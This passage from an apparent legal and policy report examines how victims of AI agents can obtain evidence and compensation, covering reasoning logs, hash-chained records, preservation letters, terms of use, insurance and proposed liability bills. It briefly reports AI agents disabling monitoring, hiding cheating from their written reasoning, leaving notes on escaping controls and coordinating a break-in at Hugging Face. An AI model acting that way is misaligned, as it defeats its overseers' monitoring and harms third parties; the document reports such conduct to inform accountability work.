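Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, so the reasoning of Alice's assistant in IMDA's example may be incomplete, even though it looks like a confession. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models leave out such influences in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned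 the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found more encouraging results in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a task was too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, its written reasoning revealed much more. Breaking into a server is probably that kind of task, but picking one flight over another may not be. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model during training for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it.

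All three studies used models that are now old, but there is little sign that the problem has gone away. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a complaint that cites OpenAI's own research, published around the start of November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

A court should therefore give more weight to what an agent's reasoning contains than to what it omits. Alice's log is decent evidence that her instruction reached the model, because the reasoning refers to it. But if a shopping agent's reasoning never mentions that the seller pays the agent's supplier a commission, the commission may still have influenced the agent. A court should give even less weight to an explanation the agent gives afterwards, since the model may be producing a plausible story from what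 is left in its memory. A court can often decide a negligence case from the tool calls and the missing safeguards without settling why the agent acted.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

An agent with enough access can also interfere with the record. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A log is much stronger evidence if separate software writes it to storage the agent can't reach.

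The company that holds the log may also be tempted to edit it. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h₆ = H(h₅, entry 6)

If somebody at the photo company later changes "824" to "412" in the sixth entry, the sixth fingerprint and all the later ones will no longer match. But a company that controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint to hide the change, so it needs to deposit the latest one with an outsider, such as a time-stamping service, soon after the event. Under EU law, unless the company proves otherwise, courts must presume that a time stamp from an officially approved service shows the right time and that the data have not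 changed since.

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was wrong when the software wrote it, or a tool call that the software never logged. Still, the technique is inexpensive, and regulated industries already meet similar requirements. American stockbrokers must keep many of their electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that tracks every change and can restore the original.

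### Who held the evidence in the Hugging Face case?

When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim had an unusually good record of its own. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had logged more than 17,000 events and used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own computers. Few victims would have had the staff or equipment to reconstruct an attack this way.

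Yet Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, because its logs covered only what happened on its own systems. OpenAI had the instruction, the model versions and the safety settings, and had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. But OpenAI did not at first connect this evidence to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

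On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant material. They thought the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and wanted the evidence kept while they investigated. Their letter lists eleven kinds of material, including records of the break-in, evidence about earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents, internal reviews, and any concerns or complaints about safeguards in testing. They had read press reports that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests and that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on escaping OpenAI's controls.

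Those materials matter because a log of the attack shows only what the agent did. A negligence claim depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand and could have done about it, and probably only OpenAI had evidence of that.

A letter cannot force a company to hand anything over. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that California disclosed its own at the start of October. When California sued on 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, still said the full extent of the violations was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports. A private person can send a preservation letter much like the states' but cannot issue an investigative subpoena before suing.

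### Who has to keep logs, and for how long?

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit duty to keep records, but it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The article specifies exactly what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. For other systems, the logging has to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a provider could argue that this doesn't include what a person saw on the screen when approving an action.

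Providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* shows, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. People have much longer to sue, with a limit of three years for a claim under the new Product Liability Directive and usually six for negligence in England. A rejected applicant who reads about a biased hiring agent a year later may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs.

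Neither article gives a victim the right to see the logs. Article 26 does require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them, so they will know there may be a log to ask for.

An agent can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can do a job in one of the sensitive areas the Act lists, which include employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Or it can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU product laws. An agent that screens CVs will normally be high-risk, but one that only books gym classes or tidies photos won't.

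General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. Under the draft, Alice's assistant might need full logs even though she only wanted a class. But the draft isn't binding, and providers could avoid the high-risk classification by rewriting their manuals and marketing to exclude hiring, credit and the other listed uses.

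The Digital Omnibus also postpones these logging duties to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The Act exempts most systems already on the market on the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that this cut-off has moved as well. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore escape the logging rules for some time.

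People like Bird will have no such duties even then, because the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) keeps the exemption for personal use. Businesses may not be ready, since IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the gaps it sees in deployers' preparations.

Outside the EU, most of the rules depend on the sector. The United States has no general law on keeping agents' logs, but since October 2025 California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, eight times the EU minimum. Federal rules make most larger employers keep hiring records for one year. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs could help trace an agent's connection, but they don't have to show its instructions. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since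 January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to keep documents about their safety measures. These documents are useful evidence of how careful a company was, but they don't record each act.

### How a victim can get the records

The first step is to send a preservation letter. AI companies have commonly deleted business customers' prompts and outputs after about 30 days, and some customers have agreements under which the company stores none. The letter should identify the event as precisely as possible and ask the recipient to suspend routine deletion. If the case may depend on how the model behaves, the letter should also ask the developer to keep that version of the model available, because developers retire old models and an expert can't rerun a test on one that no longer exists.

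In American federal courts, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and a letter from the victim makes that expectation hard to deny. If the company then carelessly loses electronic records that can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to offset the harm to the other side's case. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company normally faces no consequences for routinely deleting records before anyone complained. A victim who discovers the harm after three months may therefore have a good claim but no log to support it, and no remedy for the deletion.

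In the EU and the UK, a person can also ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The request is free and needs no reason, and the organisation usually has one month to respond. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a dentist had to give a patient a free copy of his records even though the patient wanted them in order to sue. If the displaced gym member had lived in Dublin, they could have asked the gym for its record of the cancellation, including when it happened and how the request arrived.

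The gym could black out Bird's name when answering a GDPR access request, because people are entitled only to their own data. PocketOS has no right of access because it is a company, and the GDPR does not cover what Bird does on his own computer for purely personal purposes. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, which could make requests riskier for people planning a lawsuit.

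Otherwise the victim has to go to court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, if the cost is proportionate to the case, and can subpoena outsiders such as a cloud company. English courts can order disclosure from a likely defendant before a claim starts, and from outsiders once it has begun. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive gives claimants a similar right to disclosure in cases about defective products. Most complaints about bookings and purchases belong in small-claims courts, where disclosure is usually much more limited.

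Companies often object that the records contain trade secrets. This objection is weak when the victim wants a list of tool calls and approvals, and stronger when they want standing instructions or training data. If a judge lets only lawyers and independent experts see the material, the victim can still pursue the claim, but it costs more because they have to pay an expert to review the material.

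A company can't refuse a data access request simply by claiming secrecy. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure actually applied to her data. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she gets.

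### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Keeping logs longer would help victims, but it would also mean storing more information about people who have done nothing wrong. A personal assistant's log can include its user's messages, medical appointments and card details, along with information about friends and colleagues who never agreed to use the assistant. Thieves could steal the log, and lawyers in unrelated cases could ask for it.

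Court orders to keep and disclose logs can affect people who have no part in the dispute. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving new logs until September. The court later required it to give the news organisations suing it 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. Most of the users in those conversations had no connection with the case.

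A company could sensibly keep different parts of the log for different periods. It could keep the tool calls, approvals and resulting changes for years, because they take up little space and are enough to settle most legal questions. It could delete the full text of emails and documents after a few weeks unless someone complained. If it only needs to prove which file the agent touched, it can store a fingerprint calculated from the file instead of the file itself. If a specialist recovered the Munich family's photos, the company could use the fingerprints to show which ones the agent had deleted, without having kept any of the photos. This works badly for short data such as phone numbers, because anyone can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for the match.

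## Why might a valid claim still go unpaid?

A victim with a good claim and a complete log may still get nothing, often because suing would cost more than they lost. An agent's terms of use can also limit what a user may claim. Some defendants have no insurance, no money, or no assets that a court can reach.

### When suing costs more than the loss

For someone who cares only about the money, a lawsuit makes sense if

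p × D > C

where p is the chance of winning, D is the damages and C is what the case costs the claimant. Suppose an agent's mistake costs someone $600, and an expert witness has to explain the log. The figures below are invented, and they assume that each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States.

| Route | Chance of winning | Expected damages | Cost per person | Expected result |
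|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, with a lawyer and an expert | 60% | $360 | $7,000 | $6,640 loss |
| With 4,999 others | 60% | $360 | $90 | $270 gain |
| Small-claims tribunal, no expert | 45% | $270 | $210 | $60 gain |

The person suing alone would lose money even if they were certain to win. The group of 5,000 shares one expert and one legal team, which together cost $450,000. At the tribunal, the claimant pays a $50 fee and spends eight hours on the case, valued at $20 an hour. The chance of winning is lower there because nobody explains the log.

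American lawyers usually pay the costs of a group case themselves and take a share of any winnings. With a 30% share, the lawyers here can expect $540,000, more than the $450,000 they would spend. If only 4,000 people had lost money, the lawyers could expect $432,000 and would turn the case down, even though the claims would still be worth $1.44 million on average.

Small-claims procedures work best when the claimant can prove the case with emails and screenshots, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada, and are much less suitable for disputes about how a developer trained its model. In England, the small-claims procedure generally covers claims of up to £10,000, but a party needs the judge's permission to use an expert and can recover at most £750 of the expert's fee. Singapore's tribunals hear claims of up to S$20,000 without lawyers. They deal mainly with contracts, and someone who has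 no contract with the defendant can normally bring a tort claim there only for damage to property. A person in Singapore who lost a gym booking to another customer's agent might therefore be able to claim there against the gym but not against the agent's user.

Defending a $600 claim can cost a company more than $600, so it may offer to settle. It has less reason to settle if it expects thousands of similar claims.

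### Pooling claims when every act is different

In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If they want damages, the judge must usually find that the questions the claims share outweigh the individual ones. That is fairly easy to show if a shopping agent secretly favoured sellers that paid its supplier, but harder if an agent deleted one customer's photos and booked another customer into the wrong hotel.

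Companies will probably cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) to stop customers from suing as a group. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotions, because thousands of managers had made separate decisions and the women had not shown a common policy behind them. A company could argue that its agent also makes each decision separately. The customers' best reply is that every decision came from the same product, with the same safeguard missing. A judge could then decide for everyone whether the agent should have asked before deleting anything.

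The group must still prove how much each person lost. If every $600 claim needs its own hearing, the group loses most of the savings from suing together. Good logs would help, because software could use them to calculate the losses, for example by comparing what each customer paid with the cheapest offer the agent had found.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can seek compensation for groups of consumers under a 2020 directive. The directive covers only breaches of listed EU laws, including those on product liability, data protection and unfair contract terms. Ordinary negligence is not on the list, so a group whose data an agent leaked would need to rely on data protection law.

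England is more restrictive. Only its competition law allows class actions that automatically include everyone affected. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd tried to use an older procedure to claim the same sum for each of more than four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked in secret. The Supreme Court stopped the case because he had not tried to prove what any individual had suffered. People harmed by an agent would normally have to sign up individually for a group claim, and few will do that for a small sum.

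### What the terms of use take away

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its autonomous agents, called "dots", do for them, including purchases. Users are also responsible for supervising the agents in a way that suits the task. If a payment goes wrong, the user must promptly raise it with the bank or payment company. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents, OpenAI added the section on dots in autumn 2026.

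Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which ConductAtlas found unchanged in late October 2026, make users responsible for "all Actions" that its services take for them. Users also agree not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is difficult when the agent has already acted, for example by sending an email.

The table compares these terms with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply in most of the world, and its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK and Switzerland.

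| | OpenAI, most countries | OpenAI, European consumers | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the company owes a user | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | No fixed sum | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration or small-claims court | User's local courts | Courts in San Francisco |
| Class actions | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Must users cover the company's losses from other people's claims? | Businesses only | Businesses only | Yes |

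If the caps are valid, someone who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. The Chicago user whose agent bought a $900 ticket would lose most of that money even if she won. She could avoid arbitration by going to small-claims court, but the cap would still apply there.

If a stranger successfully sued Anthropic over what a user's agent had done, Anthropic could ask the user to reimburse it, as the last row of the table shows. Someone who connects Claude to OpenClaw at home with an API key (a code that gives other software access to the model) comes under Anthropic's commercial terms instead.

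Arbitration is a private process in which an arbitrator, often a retired judge, decides the dispute. OpenAI's users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, though few people think about lawsuits at that point. Those who don't opt out must spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally before they can start arbitration. If at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file much the same claim within 90 days of each other, the arbitration company handles the claims in batches of up to 50.

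Arbitrating the claims in batches of 50 keeps only some of the savings of a group case. On the figures above, a batch is worth $18,000 on average, so the expert and lawyers would have to cost less than that. The 5,000 claimants would need 100 batches. Their lawyers could reuse much of the work, but each batch would have its own hearing, and different arbitrators could reach different results.

The liability cap, arbitration clause and ban on class actions bind users, who accept the terms when they sign up, but generally don't apply to strangers. Strangers can therefore claim their full loss in an ordinary court, although their legal claim is often weaker than a user's. The outsiders who do get rights under both companies' terms are the companies' own suppliers and business partners, who can rely on the liability limits.

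### When the terms don't hold

American courts usually enforce arbitration clauses and bans on class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple charged $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free wanted to sue on behalf of other customers too. California's rule would have allowed this, but the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode it. Judges can still reject exceptionally one-sided terms. California also doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or deliberate harm, but most claims about agents allege carelessness.

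European consumers have much more protection. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it makes the contract significantly unbalanced against them. The directive's examples include terms that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly. That is probably why OpenAI's European terms contain no fixed cap for consumers. OpenAI promises them reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses that were foreseeable or came from breaking its terms. The cap still applies to business use, so a freelance designer in Berlin whose agent ruins a client's project may be limited to $100 or a year's fees.

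The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test of fairness. The UK's older Unfair Contract Terms Act now mainly protects businesses, by requiring many exclusions of liability to be reasonable. Singapore's Act of the same name still protects consumers. Under it, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and can exclude liability for other negligent losses only where that is reasonable. The Act applies even if the contract chooses Californian law, provided the consumer lives in Singapore and signed up there. But OpenAI's worldwide terms cover Singapore, so the user might have to argue before an arbitrator that the Act applies.

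A disclaimer can also help a company at an earlier stage because, as IMDA's group noted, it may affect whether the company owed a duty of care or how far that duty went.

### Is anyone insured?

Liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder harms. If a small company's agent causes a large loss, the insurer may be the only one able to pay.

Many American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, with standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three clauses that insurers can add to exclude harm arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's summary of them:

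- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a business's products and completed work.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text and code. An agent that runs on a language model easily fits this definition. The insurer must still show that the harm arose out of the AI, but that shouldn't be hard if the model wrote the command that caused the harm.

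Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected insurers to adopt some version quickly, but thought competition for customers might hold some back. The trade report *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* describes insurers as having moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. A policy without an exclusion may cover AI by default, which is known as "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber-attacks, which insurers first covered silently, then excluded and insured separately.

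The ISO exclusions will probably change little for most people harmed by agents. General liability policies don't normally cover pure economic loss, and their standard wording doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so they usually didn't cover a deleted database or a wrong hotel booking even before the exclusions. The exclusions matter more to people whom an agent defames or physically injures.

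For financial losses, the more useful policy is errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a business's services. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for these and other policies. It removes coverage for any use or development of AI, and even for a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from an AI.

Other insurers, including Munich Re, Armilla and the start-up Testudo, offer AI cover. Independent Agent describes Testudo's policy as covering financial loss to outsiders from AI errors, as well as injury, property damage, defamation and leaked data. The policy is for companies that use other people's AI, not for those that develop or sell it.

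A policy like Testudo's may still not help every victim. It is "claims-made", so it generally pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is running. Someone who discovers the harm two years later may find that the company has cancelled the policy. The policy covers harm from AI "outputs", and an insurer might also dispute whether an unauthorised purchase counts as one.

Companies that deploy AI agents generally don't have to insure them. If a company is uninsured, the victim can recover only what the company itself can pay. In England, a victim can claim directly against an insolvent company's insurer, but only for what the policy covers, so an AI exclusion would defeat that claim.

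### Defendants who run out of money

Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It made companion chatbots, not agents, but people harmed by an agent company would face the same procedure. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued over teenagers who killed or harmed themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs along with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

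Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to use the company's intellectual property, and that offer set the baseline for an auction. On 4 November the court approved rules for selling all or most of the company's assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

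When an agent company files for bankruptcy, the filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. People with claims have to register them by a deadline, which a victim who hasn't yet discovered the harm can easily miss. Lenders with security over the company's assets generally get paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts. Most victims then share what is left with the other ordinary creditors. Suppose the company's assets sell for $30 million and $10 million goes to the creditors ahead of them. If the ordinary creditors are owed $50 million, they get 40 cents on the dollar, so a victim owed $600 gets $240. Victims usually can't pursue the buyer of the assets for the rest, because American courts often approve these sales free of earlier claims.

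A second defendant therefore helps. Garcia had also sued Google, which can afford to pay a large judgment. Someone harmed by a start-up's agent can check whether the model's developer was also at fault, although that claim is often harder to prove.

A hobbyist may have too little money to pay a claim. If their agent causes $200,000 of losses and they have $5,000 in savings, a judgment for the full amount is worth little. Home insurance often includes some personal liability cover, but usually only for injury and property damage. In the United States, a creditor can generally take at most a quarter of someone's take-home pay for an ordinary debt, and some states allow less. Bankruptcy normally cancels a debt for negligence but not for deliberate and malicious harm, so the victim of a careless hobbyist may recover less than the victim of a malicious one.

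### Defendants abroad

A foreign company may have plenty of money and still be hard to collect from, because a court can't normally seize assets in another country. The winner has to ask a court there to enforce the judgment.

How easily a user can collect a judgment can depend heavily on where they live. Under OpenAI's European terms, a user in Dublin has a contract with OpenAI's Irish company and can enforce an Irish judgment against it locally, while a user in London has a contract with the American company. Both can sue in their local courts, but the Londoner may need a second case in the United States to collect, because Britain and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. California usually recognises foreign money judgments, so a second case can work, but it isn't worth bringing over $600. Anthropic also has an Irish company, which is the contracting party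 in one version of its consumer terms.

Enforcement is much easier within the EU, where a judgment from one member state is generally enforceable in the others and most cross-border claims of up to €5,000 can use a simplified procedure. More than 170 countries have also joined a 1958 convention on enforcing arbitration awards, so a user in Singapore who wins an arbitration against an American company may find it easier to collect than one who wins in court.

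None of this helps much against an individual abroad. The victim would have to pay lawyers in two countries to find out whether the agent's owner had any money.

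## Should victims have to prove fault at all?

In most claims against the people behind an AI agent, the victim has to show that somebody was careless. Several American proposals would relax or drop that requirement, but none had become law by early December 2026. The case for dropping it is strongest when the victim is a stranger who had no say in how anyone built or used the agent. But a bill can drop the requirement and still not cover the kind of loss that most strangers suffer.

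### Hacking that nobody intended

Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, with human intruders in mind. Its main break-in offences apply to someone who *intentionally* gets into a computer without permission, so they are a poor fit for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 carried out the attack. A person who did the same could go to prison, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

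Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The gap affects compensation as well as punishment. The Act lets victims sue only over a violation of the Act, and they usually need at least $5,000 in losses. It doesn't allow them to sue under it over negligent software design. Fraud and other deliberate wrongs also require intent. So a victim who could have sued a human hacker for a deliberate wrong may have only a negligence claim when an agent did the hacking, with the difficulties over duty and financial loss. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the agent's autonomy, but a victim suing for a deliberate wrong must still prove intent.

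In rough terms, S 358, a 2025 Rhode Island bill, would have required developers to compensate people who weren't using their model if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime for a human adult. The bill did not pass that year.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, as Eastland reports. Their argument has considerable merit, because a regulator has to guess in advance which safeguards an agent will need, while a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find them itself. Courts can also apply old rules to new facts without waiting for Congress. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that there is "complete political gridlock in Washington" and that consumer protection and product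 liability law can do much of what new laws would. In August OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harm allegedly linked to ChatGPT.

But liability only motivates companies that think they might lose. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Courts answer such questions slowly, and not at all if the parties settle first, as they did in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. In September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", but these don't give victims a new claim either.

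Bessent and Sacks argue mainly against regulation. Someone who agrees with them could still want stricter liability, since on their view liability has to take the place of regulation.

### Bills that keep fault but spell out duties

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a different test for each defendant:

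- An *operator* is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A *developer* is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

In IMDA's example, Alice had no idea that her booking assistant would attack anyone, so she would not be liable. After the events of July 2026, a leading developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents can hack, so a claim against it would depend on its safeguards. That would close much of the intent gap, but the victim would still need evidence about those safeguards, and getting it is one of the hardest parts of a negligence claim today.

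"Should have known" is a low threshold for a crime punishable by prison. Before the announcement, Hawley had described a ban on *reckless* design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness is harder to prove because it normally means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. A sensible compromise would be to require recklessness for criminal penalties but only carelessness for compensation.

葉 reports that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the bill. Victims could probably also sue under the hacking law's existing civil claim, but the bill's final text would need to address that law's bar on claims over negligent software design. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended giving consumers an express right to sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack.

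The AI LEAD Act is much broader. It would let individuals and groups, as well as attorneys general, sue in federal court. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable if the claimant proved that one of these caused the harm:

1. The developer designed the system carelessly.
2. It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
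4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even though people were using or misusing it in a foreseeable way.

The fourth is strict liability, but the claimant would still have to prove a defect, which can be much like proving negligence.

The bill's definition of harm would help most people harmed by agents more than its strict liability would, because the definition includes financial and reputational injury. The Chicago user whose agent bought a $900 ticket could claim for the money, and someone defamed by an agent could also claim, though both would still have to prove one of the four points. The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's "design", so a developer couldn't easily argue that the agent's conduct was never part of the design.

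Small claims would become more practical. Courts could award lawyers' fees, and victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. These could include OpenAI's arbitration clause and the $100 minimum liability caps in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

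The bill is weaker on deployers, making them liable mainly if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. A business that carelessly gives an agent too much access has done neither, so its victims would still depend on state negligence law. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

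A third proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). It is still a discussion draft, so the standard of proof could change before she introduces a bill.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

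The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would go furthest in removing proof of fault, but only for disasters. Its model bill, which the institute summarises in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers frontier models. These are general-purpose systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. A victim would have to show that a frontier model caused the catastrophe, but not that the model was defective or that anyone was careless. The bill treats these models as the law treats blasting or storing explosives, which can cause terrible harm even when a company takes care.

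The harm must reach at least one of these thresholds, either in a single event or over twelve months:

- 100 deaths;
- 500 serious injuries;
- $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Only frontier developers would pay, not deployers or users. Victims could sue any frontier developer in the chain for the whole loss. A company that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it themselves, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

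The argument for removing the need to prove fault is mostly about evidence. Victims can't see how a developer trained its model, and the developer controls both the safeguards and the decision to release it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil also argues that a disaster could cost more than any company can pay, so the threat of liability gives companies too little reason to be careful. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, and that developers carry insurance.

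Others would use strict liability more selectively. Ohm suggested it for serious injuries and deaths linked to cyberattacks by agents. The Institute for Law & AI recommends it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under current law, a criminal's deliberate misuse of a model may break the legal link between the developer and the harm, leaving victims to sue a criminal who has no money.

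None of these proposals would help the gym member, and the Future of Life Institute's proposal would not help the Munich family either. If a court treated lost files as property damage, and recovering each family's photos cost $900, an agent would have to ruin about 1.1 million drives in a year before anyone could make a claim under it.

| Proposal | Can an individual sue? | What must they show? | Which harms? | Status in December 2026 |
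|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Probably | The operator's knowledge, or the developer's knowledge and lack of safeguards | Hacking | Announced on 1 October; not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Injury, property damage, distress, financial loss, damage to reputation | Introduced in September 2025; not law |
| CLAIM Act | Yes | Meant to be easier than now | Harm caused by AI agents | Discussion draft of 7 October |
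| Future of Life Institute | Yes | That a frontier model caused the harm | Catastrophes | Model text from July |

It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the first bill. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said they had "announced" it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had introduced it. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

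### Would strict liability go too far?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that making AI providers fully liable for all their products' output "would probably bankrupt them". The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* quotes him and adds that claimants would pursue the AI company because it has money, even when a user broke the law. The concern is economically sound, because a company earns only part of the benefit its agents bring to society. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withdraw a service that does more good than harm.

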